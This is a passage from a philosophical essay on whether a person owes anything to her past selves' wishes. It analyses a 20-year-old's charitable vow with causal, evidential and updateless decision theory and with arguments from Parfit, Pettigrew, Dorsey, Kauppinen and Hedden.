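Suppose that b is 10, c is 3 and s is 0.9. Then d must be more than 3/9, or one third. If her successor would honour her with a probability of 60% if she honours her predecessor and 20% if she doesn't, d is 0.4, and she gains 3.6 while giving up 3. If the two probabilities are 90% and 70%, she gains only 1.8, although this successor is much more likely to honour her. The argument therefore gives her little reason to honour her predecessor if her successors will honour her anyway, or if they will ignore her whatever she does.

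The condition doesn't include what the 20-year-old stands to gain. If the vow had meant ten times as much to her, the woman would have no more reason to keep it, unless her successors were likely to copy her in giving more weight to stronger wishes.

Chen recommends looking for ways to honour the past that require little sacrifice, and the model partly supports this. If the present self loses 0.5 by spending an hour at Mass and being honoured is still worth 10, d only has to exceed about 6%. But a successor who follows the same rule will also make only small sacrifices. If what she does is worth 1 to the present self, d has to exceed about 56%. A small favour helps the argument only when the self who wanted it gains much more than the self who does it loses.

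One of Chen's readers says she has several times attempted something like acausal trade with her future self, and gives three examples. She expects to break, more or less, all three agreements. One concerned an expensive college. She tried hard to find out whether she could afford it, and didn't attend. Another concerned having a second child, which she still plans to do although she remembers the agony of the first birth. She thinks her past selves would accept her reasons if they knew them. Exceptions like these needn't damage the argument, because she would want her successors to make them too. The third agreement dates from her childhood and no longer seems important to her, but she means to honour it in a less demanding form, by having more respect for what children go through.

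A successor may also have several predecessors to honour. At 60, the woman will have been a 20-year-old who wanted money for the cause and a 40-year-old who wanted work on the project. If she has learnt to honour her predecessors but can heed only one, she might choose the 20-year-old. If she is equally likely to heed either, the 40-year-old's expected gain is halved, and d has to exceed two thirds. A rule of honouring the most recent predecessor would avoid this, but under that rule the woman at 40 would consult herself at 39, who probably didn't care about the cause either.

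### Influence

Under CDT, d includes only what the woman's choice causes. Her successor will remember whether she kept the vow, and keeping it may form a habit or change how she sees herself. The self-trust that comes from an observed record is one such effect.

One of Chen's readers defends respect for ancestors as a kind of acausal bargain that makes descendants more likely to respect us. Another replies that this reasoning isn't truly acausal, because if his children weren't watching, he wouldn't expect the way he treats his elders to affect how his descendants treat him.

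He is probably right about much of the woman's reason as well. Suppose she were certain to forget by 60 whether she had kept the vow, and keeping it would not affect her habits or character. A causal decision theorist would then set d at zero and stop paying. Any remaining reason to pay would have to come from EDT or UDT.

If the reason is causal, more people can accept it, but honouring the vow is then only one way among others to influence the 60-year-old. The woman could spend the same 3 on a fund for her project or on a careful record of why it matters to her. If either would do more than honouring the vow to raise the chance that the project continues, she should do that first. One reader makes this point about the wishes of the dead. He would rather work towards his own goals than serve other people's in the hope of strengthening a norm that might later help him.

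Honouring an earlier self can also make her less likely to do it again. After twenty years of payments to a cause she doesn't care about, she might conclude that honouring an earlier self is miserable and resolve at 60 never to repeat it. Another reader raises a similar worry about binding future generations, who might abandon a commitment if it were too demanding. So d may shrink as c grows, and could become negative.

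### Correlation

Under EDT, d also includes what the woman's choice indicates about her successor but doesn't cause. Oesterheld, in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, explains this with a game adapted from Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people receive the same letter. Each can cooperate, which gives every other player $2, or defect, which gives her $5. They can't communicate, each cares only about her own money, and they learn from the letter that they were chosen because they think alike about strange problems like this one.

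A player gets $5 more by defecting, whatever the others do, so a causal decision theorist defects. But each player gets $38 if everyone cooperates and only $5 if everyone defects. An evidential decision theorist treats her own choice as evidence about the other nineteen. If cooperating raises the probability that each of them cooperates by d, it raises the amount she expects from them by 38d dollars, so she should cooperate if d is more than about 13%.

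The woman needs a higher d because she has one successor to hope for instead of nineteen fellow players. The 20-year-old can do nothing more for her, so helping the 20-year-old can't be part of an ordinary exchange. Her position is still comparable to Oesterheld's cases, because Oesterheld argues that this kind of cooperation needs no reciprocity. On this argument, an agent should help some who can't help her, because her choice may be correlated with the choices of others who can. The agents have to be alike in how they decide whether to cooperate, but they don't need to want the same things, so two selves could meet this condition while differing over causes and projects.

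Whether d is large enough depends on what the woman already knows about herself. Suppose 200 people made vows at 20 and no longer care about them at 40. A hundred of them are steadfast and have an 80% chance of honouring their predecessor on each occasion. The other hundred are changeable and have a 20% chance. Honouring at 40 has no effect on what anyone does at 60.

| | Honour at 40 | Of these, honour at 60 | Don't honour at 40 | Of these, honour at 60 |
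|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steadfast | 80 | 64 | 20 | 16 |
| Changeable | 20 | 4 | 80 | 16 |
| Everyone | 100 | 68 | 100 | 32 |

If the woman has no idea which type she is, d is 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36. That is slightly more than a third, so under EDT she should keep the vow, although under CDT d is zero. If she knows that she is steadfast, her successor has an 80% chance of honouring her whatever she does now, so d is zero under EDT too. The argument fails even if she is only 90% sure that she is steadfast, because d falls to about 0.17, and honouring her predecessor gains her 1.5 but loses her 3.

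The result is the same if she is 90% sure that she is changeable. This may explain the doubt in *Taking into account preferences of past selves* about whether the motive is enough for someone who rarely acts on it. A person who has ignored her earlier selves for years has strong evidence about what her later selves are like, and honouring one old wish will hardly change it. Most people have such evidence by 40. Oesterheld similarly concedes that the evidence from people's own choices matters less in dealings between people on Earth, because they usually know enough about one another already.

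The woman also has to decide which of her later choices resemble this one. Keeping the vow might show that she honours her predecessors, or that she finds it hard to stop a regular payment. In the second case, she may be paying for the cause at 60 and neglecting the project. Dropping the vow could mean that she ignores her earlier selves, or only that she ignores what she wanted before she was 25. When one of Chen's readers defended honouring the past by appeal to timeless decision theory, a relative of UDT, another replied that such informal arguments easily turn into "reference class tennis", in which each side answers the other by choosing a different group of similar cases.

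An evidential decision theorist can't choose the group by taste, because d is the difference between two probabilities that she should estimate using everything she knows. If the payment looks more like inertia than respect, d is smaller. But the objection does show that the woman has little evidence. She has lived one life and may never have faced quite this choice, and a different but reasonable description of it could move d across the one-third threshold. This would hardly matter if c were small, but here it is a tenth of her income.

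### A shared policy and the last self

The final self has no successor, so for her s is zero and the argument fails. It can also fail for the earlier selves if they know which of them will be last. Suppose the woman's last self is the 70-year-old. At 60 she can foresee that her 70-year-old self will refuse regardless of what she does now, so she has nothing to gain and refuses too. The 50-year-old can foresee this in turn, and so on back to 30. The same happens in a series of temptations with a known end. CDT and EDT both give this result if every self knows her position and expects later selves to reason correctly.

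One of Chen's readers describes honouring the past as a chain of cooperation. If Chen at 27 finds that he won't keep the commitments he made at 17, he has strong evidence that he will ignore his present ones at 37, which threatens any plan that takes longer than a decade. Backward induction from a known last link breaks this chain, though the reader recommends adding it.

People seldom know which self will be their last. If there were always a 90% chance of another successor, the unravelling would have no starting point. But the chance falls with age. In the model, once it is below 30%, no value of d is high enough, because d can't be more than 1. If the woman can foresee the age when this will happen, the self just before that age can expect her successor to refuse, and the unravelling starts there. In practice few people reason so exactly, and an old woman may keep an old promise out of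 habit. If that were likely enough, her younger selves could still hope that their successors would honour them.

UDT treats the last self differently. An updateless agent compares policies, and if every self follows the same policy, choosing to honour means that they all do. Take the selves at 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70. Each of them has a predecessor, since the 20-year-old came before them all, and each except the last has a successor. Suppose the agent doesn't know which of the five she is and thinks each equally likely. If they all honour their predecessors, she always pays 3 and has a four in five chance of receiving 10. The policy is worth

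0.8 · 10 − 3 = 5

on average, while a policy of never honouring is worth 0.

She might prefer to make an exception for the last self. Then the 70-year-old keeps her 3, but the 60-year-old gives up 3 and receives nothing, so the average falls to (3 · 10 − 4 · 3)/5 = 3.6. Under the best policy, therefore, the 70-year-old honours her predecessor, although she knows by then that nobody will honour her. Like the woman who pays Omega after tails, she follows a good policy in a case where it leaves her worse off.

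These averages assume that the five selves' gains can be compared. The 60-year-old's 10 and the 70-year-old's 3 are each measured by that self's own values. If a unit for the 70-year-old counted for more than about three times as much as a unit for the 60-year-old, the policy with the exception would be better. Oesterheld calls such comparisons difficult and begins by assuming that they can be made. We need them to say that the first four selves' gains justify the last self's loss, but not to say that each of those four does better if everyone honours than if nobody does, since each ends up 7 ahead by her own values.

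The policy also has to be judged from some point of view. Standard UDT uses one utility function for the whole agent, but here the woman has to add up the preferences of five selves and ignore what she knows about her age. Neither step follows from being updateless. She can remember being 20, but she has never thought herself equally likely to be 30 or 70. In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni objects to a similar prior because no earlier self ever endorsed it.

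Even if the woman accepts this viewpoint, her successors may not. She could find UDT convincing at 40 and have given it up by 60. Let r be the chance that a successor follows the policy, and suppose that a successor who doesn't follow it never honours anybody. The policy is then worth 8r − 3 to a self who follows it, which is positive only if r is above 37.5%. Her 20-year-old self had never heard of the theory, and she can't make her other selves share its policy just by adopting it at 40.

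### Repaying a prediction and being kind to successors

So far the woman has honoured a predecessor in the hope that a successor will honour her. Christiano uses his example of the creature whose goals change every midnight to describe two other ways selves with different aims might cooperate.

In one arrangement, Tuesday's self returns a favour from Monday's self. Suppose that on Monday the creature can lay in supplies, worth 10 to Tuesday's self, for whatever it will want to do on Tuesday. Monday's self does this only if it predicts that Tuesday's self, on finding the supplies, will spend some time on Monday's art, a loss of 3 to Tuesday's self. Its predictions are right 90% of the time. An updateless creature returns the favour, because under the prior that policy is worth 0.9 × (10 − 3) = 6.3 to Tuesday's self, while a policy of never returning it is worth 0.1 × 10 = 1.

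Once Tuesday's self has found the supplies, however, repaying leaves it 3 worse off and brings no benefit that counts under either CDT or EDT. It is in the same position as Parfit's hitchhiker when she reaches the bank.

In the comments on *What We Owe the Past*, the reader who appealed to timeless decision theory argues that past people are more likely to have taken his preferences into account if they expected him to honour theirs. Another reader mentions people who ask charitable funders to pay for finished work, saying they did it only because they expected the funders to pay. A funder who agrees is repaying people who acted on a prediction that it would pay, but it also has a causal reason to pay, because others will see it do so and start work of their own.

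The woman has this reason only if the 20-year-old did something for her that depended on expecting her to keep the vow. Perhaps the 20-year-old trained for a well-paid profession she disliked, only because she expected to give away a tenth of the salary, and the woman now enjoys the rest. If the career is worth 10 to the woman and the payments cost her 3, an updateless woman keeps paying as long as the 20-year-old's prediction had more than about a 59% chance of being right. It is hard to predict one's own behaviour that reliably twenty years ahead. And if the 20-year-old would have trained for the profession anyway, the woman does not have this reason to keep paying. The debt of gratitude that Pettigrew suggests in Open for Debate differs because it depends on the sacrifice and not on any forecast.

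Christiano also suggests that Tuesday's self might help Wednesday's. If the creature reasons in much the same way each day, selves who help their successors tend to have had predecessors who helped them. Suppose that helping takes 3 units of value from the helper and gives the recipient 10, and that Monday's self made the same choice as Tuesday's with probability q. Before it knows what Monday's self did, Tuesday's self can expect 10q − 3 if it helps and 10(1 − q) if it doesn't, so it should help if q is above 65%. Christiano adds that this only works if preventing the change in its goals would take a lot of resources, since otherwise Tuesday's self would do better to preserve its own goals.

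One of Christiano's readers objected that Tuesday's self can find out how helpful Monday's self was. If the supplies are already in the cupboard, refusing to help Wednesday's self won't make them disappear, and an evidential decision theorist who has seen them knows this. The reader thought both suggestions would work only if Tuesday's self was uncertain what Monday's self had done, or cared about worlds that didn't seem real. Christiano agreed that this kind of cooperation needs agents who follow UDT or who are unsure whether they exist only in somebody's imagination. He said that anyone unsympathetic to UDT could cut the passage. He had included it to answer UDT's supporters, who might otherwise call the creature unreasonable for working against itself.

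The exception for uncertain agents arises when Monday's self makes its prediction by imagining Tuesday's self in such detail that Tuesday's self may wonder whether it is the imagined one. If it is, its decision to repay would cause Monday's self to lay in the supplies. Even a causal decision theorist who cared about the real Tuesday's self could count that as a reason to repay. But the agent would also have to guess why somebody was imagining it. Another reader points out that a predictor might be running the simulation to reward those who refuse. The woman with the vow can probably ignore all this, because what she imagined at 20 about being 40 was too sketchy to be mistaken for the real experience.

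The argument from successors differs from both suggestions because it concerns the future. At 40, the woman can't yet observe whether her 60-year-old self will honour her. So EDT can count her choice as evidence about what her older self will do, and CDT can count its influence on her older self, without appealing to worlds she knows are not real.

| What the self does | What would make it worthwhile | CDT | EDT | UDT |
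|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honours a predecessor | A successor will honour it | If it influences the successor enough | If its act is strong enough evidence about the successor | If the selves share a policy and their gains can be added |
| Repays a predecessor | The predecessor helped because it predicted repayment | No | Only before it learns whether the predecessor helped | If the prediction was reliable enough |
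| Helps a successor | The predecessor reasoned alike and helped it | No | Only before it learns whether the predecessor helped | If the selves reason enough alike |

The table leaves out Tuesday's ordinary influence on Wednesday. A self that helps its successor may set an example for it or become easier for it to forgive, but neither effect can change what the self's own predecessor already did.

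### Affection instead of a bargain

The college applicant who wrote *Taking into account preferences of past selves* was uneasy about making a contract with himself, because he was not dealing with a stranger. He thought there ought to be a gentler way to get the same result, and wanted his later self to heed him out of camaraderie and a wish for its past self to be happy. A reader agreed, and advised him to think of love, respect and understanding instead of trade. The reader told him "It's not a contract, it's persuasion", since writing down what he cares about and why might shape what his later self values.

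The model can include the woman's affection for her 20-year-old self. If honouring that self is worth an amount a to her for its own sake, she should do it when s · d · b + a is more than c. With a at 1, d has to exceed only 22%, and with a above 3 she needs no argument about successors. Affection can also give her last self, who may have nothing to gain, a reason to honour the person she was.

But the woman might remember the earnest 20-year-old fondly and still not want to give away a tenth of her income. The same reader recommends honouring the parts of a past self that one remembers fondly, and most of those will be parts one still likes. One of Chen's readers imagines having lost or gained a religion, and says he might then spend an occasional day living by his old outlook to stay in touch with that part of himself. He would do this for his own sake, not out of obligation. A day like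 that might please the 20-year-old, but it would raise very little money for the cause.

Affection can also lead an earlier self to ask for less. Another of Chen's readers remembers his grandfather telling him several times that he was a grandson with his own life and wouldn't always want to spend much time with an old man. The reader took this as permission, and plans to give his own grandchildren the same permission. If the woman at 40 feels this way about herself at 60, she hopes the project lasts but doesn't want her older self to continue it out of duty. Being honoured is then worth little to her, and premise 1 no longer gives her a reason to keep the vow.

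If she does want her older self to continue, she can try to earn that self's affection. She could keep a diary of the project, explain what she hoped it would achieve, and make it pleasant to return to. This might persuade the 60-year-old, and she could do it whether or not she went on paying for the cause.

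## Whether a past desire is a reason in itself

Suppose the woman at 40 has no fondness for her 20-year-old self and doesn't think her 60-year-old self will follow her example. Keeping the vow then gets her nothing she wants. She might still have a reason to keep it if her wish at 20 matters in its own right.

### Losing a desire and rejecting it

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit recalls that when he was young he wanted most of all to be a poet. He wanted this whether or not he would still want it later. As he got older, he lost the desire. In a passage that Pettigrew quotes in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Parfit asks whether his earlier desire gives him any reason to try to write poems now.

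Many everyday desires are conditional on our still having them later. Someone who plans at breakfast to swim at noon usually wants to swim only if she still feels like it then. The 20-year-old's wish for her cause did not depend on her continuing to hold it, so at 40 she can still fulfil or frustrate it.

The philosopher Richard Brandt thought such wishes should not affect her decision. He found it strange that a person deciding what to do for himself should go partly by what he wanted ten years ago. R. M. Hare gives an example that seems to support Brandt's view. A small boy wants to drive trains. At 18, he is about to start a doctorate in Greek literature when somebody unexpectedly offers him a job as an engine driver.

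Pettigrew uses an example to show how much Brandt's view excludes. He imagines Blandine, who for years wanted above all to explore emotion through music. Two weeks ago her values changed, and now she most wants to study particle physics. Friends invite her to join a band on the day a university offers her a place. On Brandt's view, past desires never count, so she must choose exactly as she would if she had always wanted to be a physicist.

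Brandt's view is easier to accept if Blandine now thinks her old desire was a mistake. On the view Pettigrew calls objectivism, some things really are worth more than others, and what a person values reflects her best estimate of their worth. Blandine's old estimates then give her no separate reason to act, just as Monday's weather forecast gives no extra information once Tuesday's forecast incorporates it.

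The woman with the vow has stopped caring about the cause without concluding that it is worth less. An objectivist might find that suspicious and advise her to reconsider the cause, but if she came to value it again, she would be acting on a present desire. Pettigrew rejects objectivism, so he doesn't think that her new values have already taken account of her old ones. That removes one argument for ignoring the old ones, but it doesn't yet give her a reason to give them weight.

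Brandt considers an apparent counterexample that he attributes to Parfit and James Griffin. Bill has been an atheist all his adult life and has taken pride in facing death without religious comfort. On his deathbed he is terrified and wants a priest. If past desires don't count, he should send for one, which many people find hard to accept. Brandt replies that Bill's new desire is not "ideal" and that he should ignore it. But Brandt also says Bill should ignore his old desires, so, as Pettigrew observes, Bill would have nothing left on which to base his decision.

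Pettigrew thinks that Bill's values haven't changed. He still cares more about integrity than about comfort, but terror keeps him from acting on his values. Pettigrew contrasts him with Brenda, another atheist, who sees Michelangelo's *Pietà* on a trip to the Vatican, goes back to it every day, and finds God. A car accident on the way home leaves her dying, and she asks for a priest. Few people would tell her to respect her years of atheism. So Bill's case may show only that he should act on the values he still has. The woman with the vow is more like Brenda, since her values have changed.

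### How a past self could gain

She would have more reason to fulfil her old wish if doing so benefited her 20-year-old self. That seems impossible, because nothing she does at 40 can cause anything to happen to her at 20.

Antti Kauppinen, in *Prudence, Sunk Costs, and the Temporally Extended Self*, answers with an observation by the philosopher Arthur Danto. Even a chronicler who knew everything happening in 1618 could not have known that the Thirty Years War had begun. The later fighting didn't cause anything to happen in 1618, but it made the events of that year the start of a thirty-year war. If a person's welfare at 20 depends partly on what her efforts lead to, what she does at 40 can affect how well things went for her at 20.

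Dale Dorsey, in *Prudence and past selves* (2018), also holds that a person can benefit her past selves, in at least two ways. In Kauppinen's account of his view, she can make their projects succeed or bring about what they favoured. Pettigrew similarly thinks that to benefit someone is to bring the world closer to what she values, as long as it is permissible to value it. You benefit a friend by giving money to her favourite charity on her behalf, even if she never finds out. By that standard, the woman benefits her 20-year-old self whenever she pays.

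Kauppinen doesn't think that satisfying an old preference is enough to benefit someone. If he had longed at 11 to spend his 50th birthday on a rollercoaster, and now dreads the idea, a ride would do the boy no good. But suppose he had worked hard to publish a collection of poems and had given up. If a friend now found a publisher, that would be good for him in one respect, because his efforts would have led to something. To support this, he describes two students who study hard for an entrance exam and die before they hear the results. Both may have thought they had done well, but only one passed. Kauppinen holds that this student's life went better in one respect.

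On his view, a 20-year-old who only wished the cause well would have left the woman nothing to honour, but one who worked for it for years might have left her something. Pettigrew and Dorsey both allow the wish itself to count. Intuitions about the dead student don't settle which view is right, because he both wanted to pass and worked for it.

The woman could agree that her past can go better or worse and still not care. Most people would rather have been to the dentist yesterday than have to go tomorrow, so they don't seem to mind past pain as much as future pain. Parfit noticed that shame is different, because a person is as mortified by something shameful she did last year as by the thought of doing it next year. Kauppinen takes this to suggest that success and failure should matter to us equally whenever they happen. Bricker considers how one might judge a life after it has ended, when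 all its desires belong to the past. From that point of view, it would be arbitrary to favour the desires she had at 40. But Bricker is addressing people who already want their lives to develop as wholes, and the woman may not be one of them.

### Dorsey's appeal to fairness

Dorsey's other argument applies to her even if she doesn't care about her past. As Kauppinen reconstructs it, someone who starts knitting a sweater depends on her later selves to finish it, and is committed to their doing so. She expects them to recognise the work she has already put in, in the way a teacher expects homework, as something they ought to do whether or not they are likely to. But she is also a later self of her past selves. If she gives no weight to their projects, she refuses them the consideration she expects from her own later selves. Dorsey calls this combination "normatively unsavory". It resembles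 expecting one person to return a favour while refusing to return the same favour to someone else.

The woman at 40 seems to have this combination, since she hopes her project will outlast her interest in it and is about to abandon her 20-year-old self's cause. Dorsey's argument would apply to her even if she could do nothing to make her 60-year-old self more likely to heed her.

However, she can also make her attitudes consistent by only hoping that her older self will continue the project, rather than thinking that her older self ought to. She would then be treating both selves alike, and the cause would get nothing. Dorsey might reply that nobody can seriously take on a long project without thinking that their later self ought to continue it. But people start writing novels knowing that they may lose interest, and they can plan the work so that the first few chapters are worth having on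 their own.

Kauppinen objects that Dorsey alternates between two ideas of a self. If the woman at 20 and the woman at 40 are distinct selves, the older one may owe something to the younger, but she doesn't owe it to herself, so ignoring the younger one isn't imprudent. If they are the same person, neither can do the other a favour. The 20-year-old's success is part of the woman's own success, and she has the same reason to care about it as about the rest of her life.

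Kauppinen thinks a person's earlier and later selves are the same person. He agrees with Julia Nefsky and Sergio Tenenbaum, who argue that much of the puzzle about them comes from describing them as if they were different people. If he decides to phone his grandmother once he has finished a paragraph, and then phones her, his earlier self hasn't given orders to anybody else.

His objection is less convincing if the selves are distinct. Someone can be unfair without being imprudent, so Dorsey's complaint might still hold as a moral one. Kauppinen finds that implausible because selves that exist for only an instant cannot have duties. *Prudence and Perdurance* defends prudence between selves in a different way, arguing that if a person is made up of successive stages, ordinary means-end reasons are enough to give each stage a reason to promote the wellbeing of all the others. This is easier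 to believe of future stages, which can carry out what the present one wants, than of past ones.

Even if the woman is one person throughout, it doesn't follow that she should keep the vow. Kauppinen imagines that a cult brought him up to fill a lake with rubbish, and that he left halfway through and began developing recyclable solar cells. He could now complete either project with equal ease. He should choose the solar cells, but only because they are more worthwhile. If he had started with solar cells and the cult had converted him just before a breakthrough, it would be better for him to finish the cells, provided the cult didn't make him suffer too much for it.

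When an old project and a new one are equally worthwhile, Kauppinen gives priority to the new one. Intentions let a person organise her life only if they rule out competing plans until she reconsiders. So if the woman's old cause and her new project are equally good, she should normally work on the project. If the cause is clearly better, she has a reason to return to it, but someone who had never made the vow would also have a reason to take it up. Her history adds only the chance to make her earlier efforts more successful.

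### What a sacrifice earns

Pettigrew tries to show that a past self can have a claim of its own. His first example is Roshni, whose grandmother has recently died. Her grandmother worked long hours to pay for the schooling of Roshni's mother, and later gave up painting and country walks to teach Roshni poetry, music and mathematics. Roshni is leaning slightly against going to university, but knows that her grandmother wanted her to go. If she goes for that reason, few people would say that she has made a mistake. Blandine's past selves also made sacrifices, practising and studying while their friends were out enjoying themselves. Pettigrew concludes that she may give their values some weight too, which is enough to refute Brandt.

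The two cases differ because Roshni's grandmother never stopped valuing education, whereas Blandine stopped valuing music. Pettigrew replies that none of Blandine's past selves changed its mind; each ceased to exist with its values intact, as the grandmother did. This reply depends on treating the selves as separate, and Kauppinen would not accept it.

Pettigrew then makes the stronger claim that Blandine is obliged to give her past selves some weight. According to his Beneficiary Principle, a self that has justly benefited from certain sacrifices by its past selves must give their preferences some weight. A larger sacrifice creates a stronger obligation and requires more weight. The obligation is weaker if the later self didn't seek the benefit and can't give it up. He is less sure that the size of the benefit matters. If two friends each spend a week planning a birthday surprise for you,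 and one has a much better idea, you seem to owe them the same.

Robert Nozick objected to principles of this kind by arguing that throwing a book into someone's house doesn't entitle you to demand payment for it. Pettigrew answers that an obligation can exist even if it would be wrong to enforce it. He adds that people have some obligations they never agreed to, such as helping an elderly person who has fallen in the street. But he concedes that this comparison is limited, because anyone ought to want to help, whereas a past self may have wanted something that the present self has no independent reason to want.

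Pettigrew also has to deal with people who do favours to make others feel obliged to them. He says that they are investing rather than making a sacrifice. An act is a sacrifice only if the person neither expects compensation nor aims at something that would compensate her. So Roshni's grandmother made no sacrifice if she taught Roshni with the intention that she should go to university, but she did make one if she only wanted Roshni to be able to go if she wished.

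This condition excludes many of the past selves one might want to honour. If the 20-year-old trained for a well-paid profession only because she expected to give part of the salary away, her training was an investment, so the Beneficiary Principle doesn't apply. Pettigrew first says that Blandine practised and studied in pursuit of her music, which would make that work an investment too. When he applies the principle to her, he supposes instead that she wanted to leave her later self in a strong position to choose, but choosing physics would fulfil that aim.

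Pettigrew also gives an example that doesn't involve sacrifice. A kidnapper holds a group of people and lets only one of them make decisions at a time, each in turn. Pettigrew thinks whoever has the power should take the others' preferences into account. He points out that a life has the same structure, because the power to decide passes from each self to the next. If the comparison holds, the 20-year-old's wish deserves some weight whether or not she gave anything up. But unlike the 20-year-old, the other captives will have to live with the decision. She has also had her turn, when she could have given money to the cause.

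### Deciding as a group of selves

If past selves have a claim, the woman needs a way to weigh it against what she wants now. Pettigrew compares a person to a group of artisans who each make a different part of an elaborate clock. Each self makes its own decisions, but does so on behalf of them all. The weighted average for an option a can then include any number of selves:

V(a) = Σ_i α_i · U_i(a),

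where U_i(a) is how much self i values the option and α_i is the weight of that self. The weights add up to 1. If the results of an option are uncertain, the present self uses only its own probabilities. Alex's old faith in play pumps would therefore have no influence, although Alex's old wish to do good would.

Suppose that the woman's selves at 20, 40 and 60 value keeping and dropping the vow as follows.

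| | Self at 20 | Self at 40 | Self at 60 | Average with weights 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | Average with weights 0.3, 0.45, 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the vow | 10 | 2 | 3 | 3.9 | 4.65 |
| Drop the vow | 0 | 6 | 5 | 4.5 | 3.95 |

With the first set of weights, she should drop the vow. With the second, she should keep it, even though the two selves who would rather she dropped it have 70% of the weight between them. This is because the 20-year-old's preference is stronger. She favours keeping the vow by 10, while the other two favour dropping it by 4 and 2. If those two share the remaining weight in roughly these proportions, the decision switches to keeping the vow when the 20-year-old's weight reaches about 25%.

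The choice between 20% and 30% therefore decides the case, and Pettigrew doesn't think rationality settles that choice. He finds few limits on how a person may set her weights, and those he accepts are closer to moral requirements than to rational ones. Mostly he offers considerations she might want to reflect on. Their common theme is Parfit's idea that we should care more about the selves to whom we are more strongly connected. One self can be connected to another by having made a sacrifice for it or by sharing its memories, beliefs or values.

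This last kind of connection creates a difficulty for the vow, because if the woman gives less weight to selves whose values differ from hers, she gives the least weight to those who would most change her decision. However, Pettigrew mentions another of Parfit's claims, that a person can cancel the obligation created by a promise only if she is strongly connected to the self it was made to. If this is also true of vows, a woman who is only weakly connected to her 20-year-old self has less reason to consider that self's wishes but also less authority to release herself from the vow.

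She could instead ask which values she would prefer to have. Pettigrew warns that these preferences often change along with the values they concern. At 20 she may have been glad that she cared about the cause, and at 40 she may be glad that she no longer does. She would then have to decide which attitude to trust.

The calculation also assumes that a unit means the same to all three selves. Doubling the 20-year-old's numbers affects the comparison as much as doubling her weight relative to the others, so a weight of 30% means little unless we know the scale. If her numbers should be 5 and 0 instead of 10 and 0, the second set of weights gives 3.15 for keeping the vow and 3.95 for dropping it, so the woman should drop it after all.

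The zero-one rule could set a common scale by giving each self's worst outcome a value of 0 and its best a value of 1. If keeping and dropping the vow are the only outcomes, the rule treats every self as caring equally about the choice. The decision then becomes a weighted vote, and with the second set of weights, keeping scores 0.3 and dropping scores 0.7. But the rule cannot represent her having cared more about everything at 20 than she does at 40. She might do better to match the scales using things that mattered equally to her at both ages, such as avoiding a broken leg, though she would need some way of knowing that they had mattered equally.

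Weights based on connection also change as she gets older. Suppose that at 20 she gives her present self a weight of 0.5, her 40-year-old self 0.3 and her 60-year-old self 0.2. Keeping the vow is then worth 6.2 and dropping it 2.8, so she plans to keep it. At 40 she uses the first set of weights in the table and drops it. She could have foreseen this at 20, so she is not dynamically consistent. She might pay a lawyer at 20 to make the vow binding and another at 40 to get her out of it. She would then drop the vow, just as she would have without the lawyers, but she would have paid both fees.

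She could avoid this by using the same weights at every age. If each self gets a third of the weight, keeping the vow is always worth 5 and dropping it about 3.7. Pettigrew denies that rationality requires equal weights, because they might alienate her from her own decisions. At 40 she would be making a sacrifice for something she doesn't care about because of a self she has long outgrown. He accepts that people with changing weights can be exploited in the way the two lawyers illustrate, but doesn't think this makes them irrational. So his method can give her 20-year-old self some weight at 40 without requiring her to keep to that self's plan.

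### Past effort and sunk costs

An economist might suspect that the woman is only reluctant to waste the money she has already given. In Kauppinen's example, someone pays $120 for a ticket to see one band and then gets a free ticket to see a band he likes much better on the same night. He can't sell the first ticket. If he uses it anyway to avoid wasting the $120, he is honouring a sunk cost, and Kauppinen agrees that this is irrational.

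Standard decision theory doesn't explain why. It requires preferences to be coherent but doesn't restrict what they are about. The ticket holder can coherently prefer the second band to the first and still prefer "the first band with the ticket used" to "the second band with the ticket wasted". To call this irrational, Kauppinen argues, we need to say that using the ticket does the ticket holder no good. Kauppinen therefore defines a sunk cost as a past investment whose value to the person won't noticeably change, whatever she does now or later. The ticket is a sunk cost because using it won't make buying it a better investment. The value of other past investments can still change, and Kauppinen thinks it can be rational to take those investments into account.

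Kauppinen gives the example of Jerry, a lawyer who nearly lost his life to addiction in his twenties. Jerry can work for a charity that helps immigrants or for one that helps young people, many of whom have problems with drugs or alcohol. He would be as happy and do as much good in one job as in the other. But if he works with the young people, he can use what he learnt in his worst years, and those years will no longer be a total loss. Kauppinen thinks this is a good reason to choose that job. The reason doesn't come from any past desire, since Jerry wanted to get drunk at the time. So a person can have a reason to make something of her past without having a reason to do what she wanted then.

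In another example, Kathy has spent nine years campaigning successfully against a company's genetically modified cattle feed, which harms the animals. The company offers her a superb private laboratory. If she accepts, she will have to give up her campaign, and the company will soon undo what she has achieved. Anyone in her position would have a moral reason to refuse, but Kauppinen thinks she also has a reason of self-interest, because she would be ruining her own achievement. However, our sympathy with her refusal may come entirely from concern for the cattle.

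Kauppinen also holds that effort makes success more meaningful and failure worse. One of his fossil hunters plans an expedition to Peru for months and digs up a complete brachiosaurus after two weeks of backbreaking work. The other drinks at a bar while a stray dog brings her the same skeleton bone by bone. The first hunter's effort makes her success mean more, but it gives her a reason to continue only while it can still lead to something.

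Whether the woman would waste her earlier gifts by stopping at 40 depends on what they paid for. If each payment bought vaccines, those gifts have already succeeded, and stopping takes nothing away from them. If she has spent years paying for a hospital that will stand half-built without her, stopping would waste her earlier gifts, and on Kauppinen's view she has a reason to continue that a new donor wouldn't have. But if another donor offered to finish the hospital, she could stop without wasting her gifts, though her wish at 20 that she give for the rest of her life would still go unfulfilled.

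## The view that each self answers only to its own reasons

If the half-built hospital gives the woman a reason to keep paying even though she no longer cares about it, what is rational for her depends on her past as well as her present state of mind. In *Time-Slice Rationality*, the philosopher Brian Hedden denies that the attitudes a person ought to have now depend directly on the attitudes she has at other times. He also holds that her beliefs about her own attitudes at other times should play the same role in her reasoning as her beliefs about other people's attitudes. Her past can still matter indirectly, for example through what she remembers of it.

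### Hedden's reasons

Hedden begins with a case that seems to count against his view. Frank, a physicist, adopts one interpretation of quantum mechanics at breakfast and changes his mind three times by tea, without learning anything new. Physicists at a conference hold the same range of opinions between them. Frank seems irrational and they don't, which suggests that a person has to agree with her earlier self in a way that she need not agree with other people.

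Hedden thinks the difference lies in the evidence. The physicists have presumably seen different evidence, and they ought to agree if they had all seen the same evidence. Frank's evidence stays the same all day, so his opinion should as well. This explanation assumes that a body of evidence supports only one opinion. Even if that is true of beliefs, it isn't obviously true of wants. The woman could have had the same evidence at 20 and at 40 and still have wanted different things.

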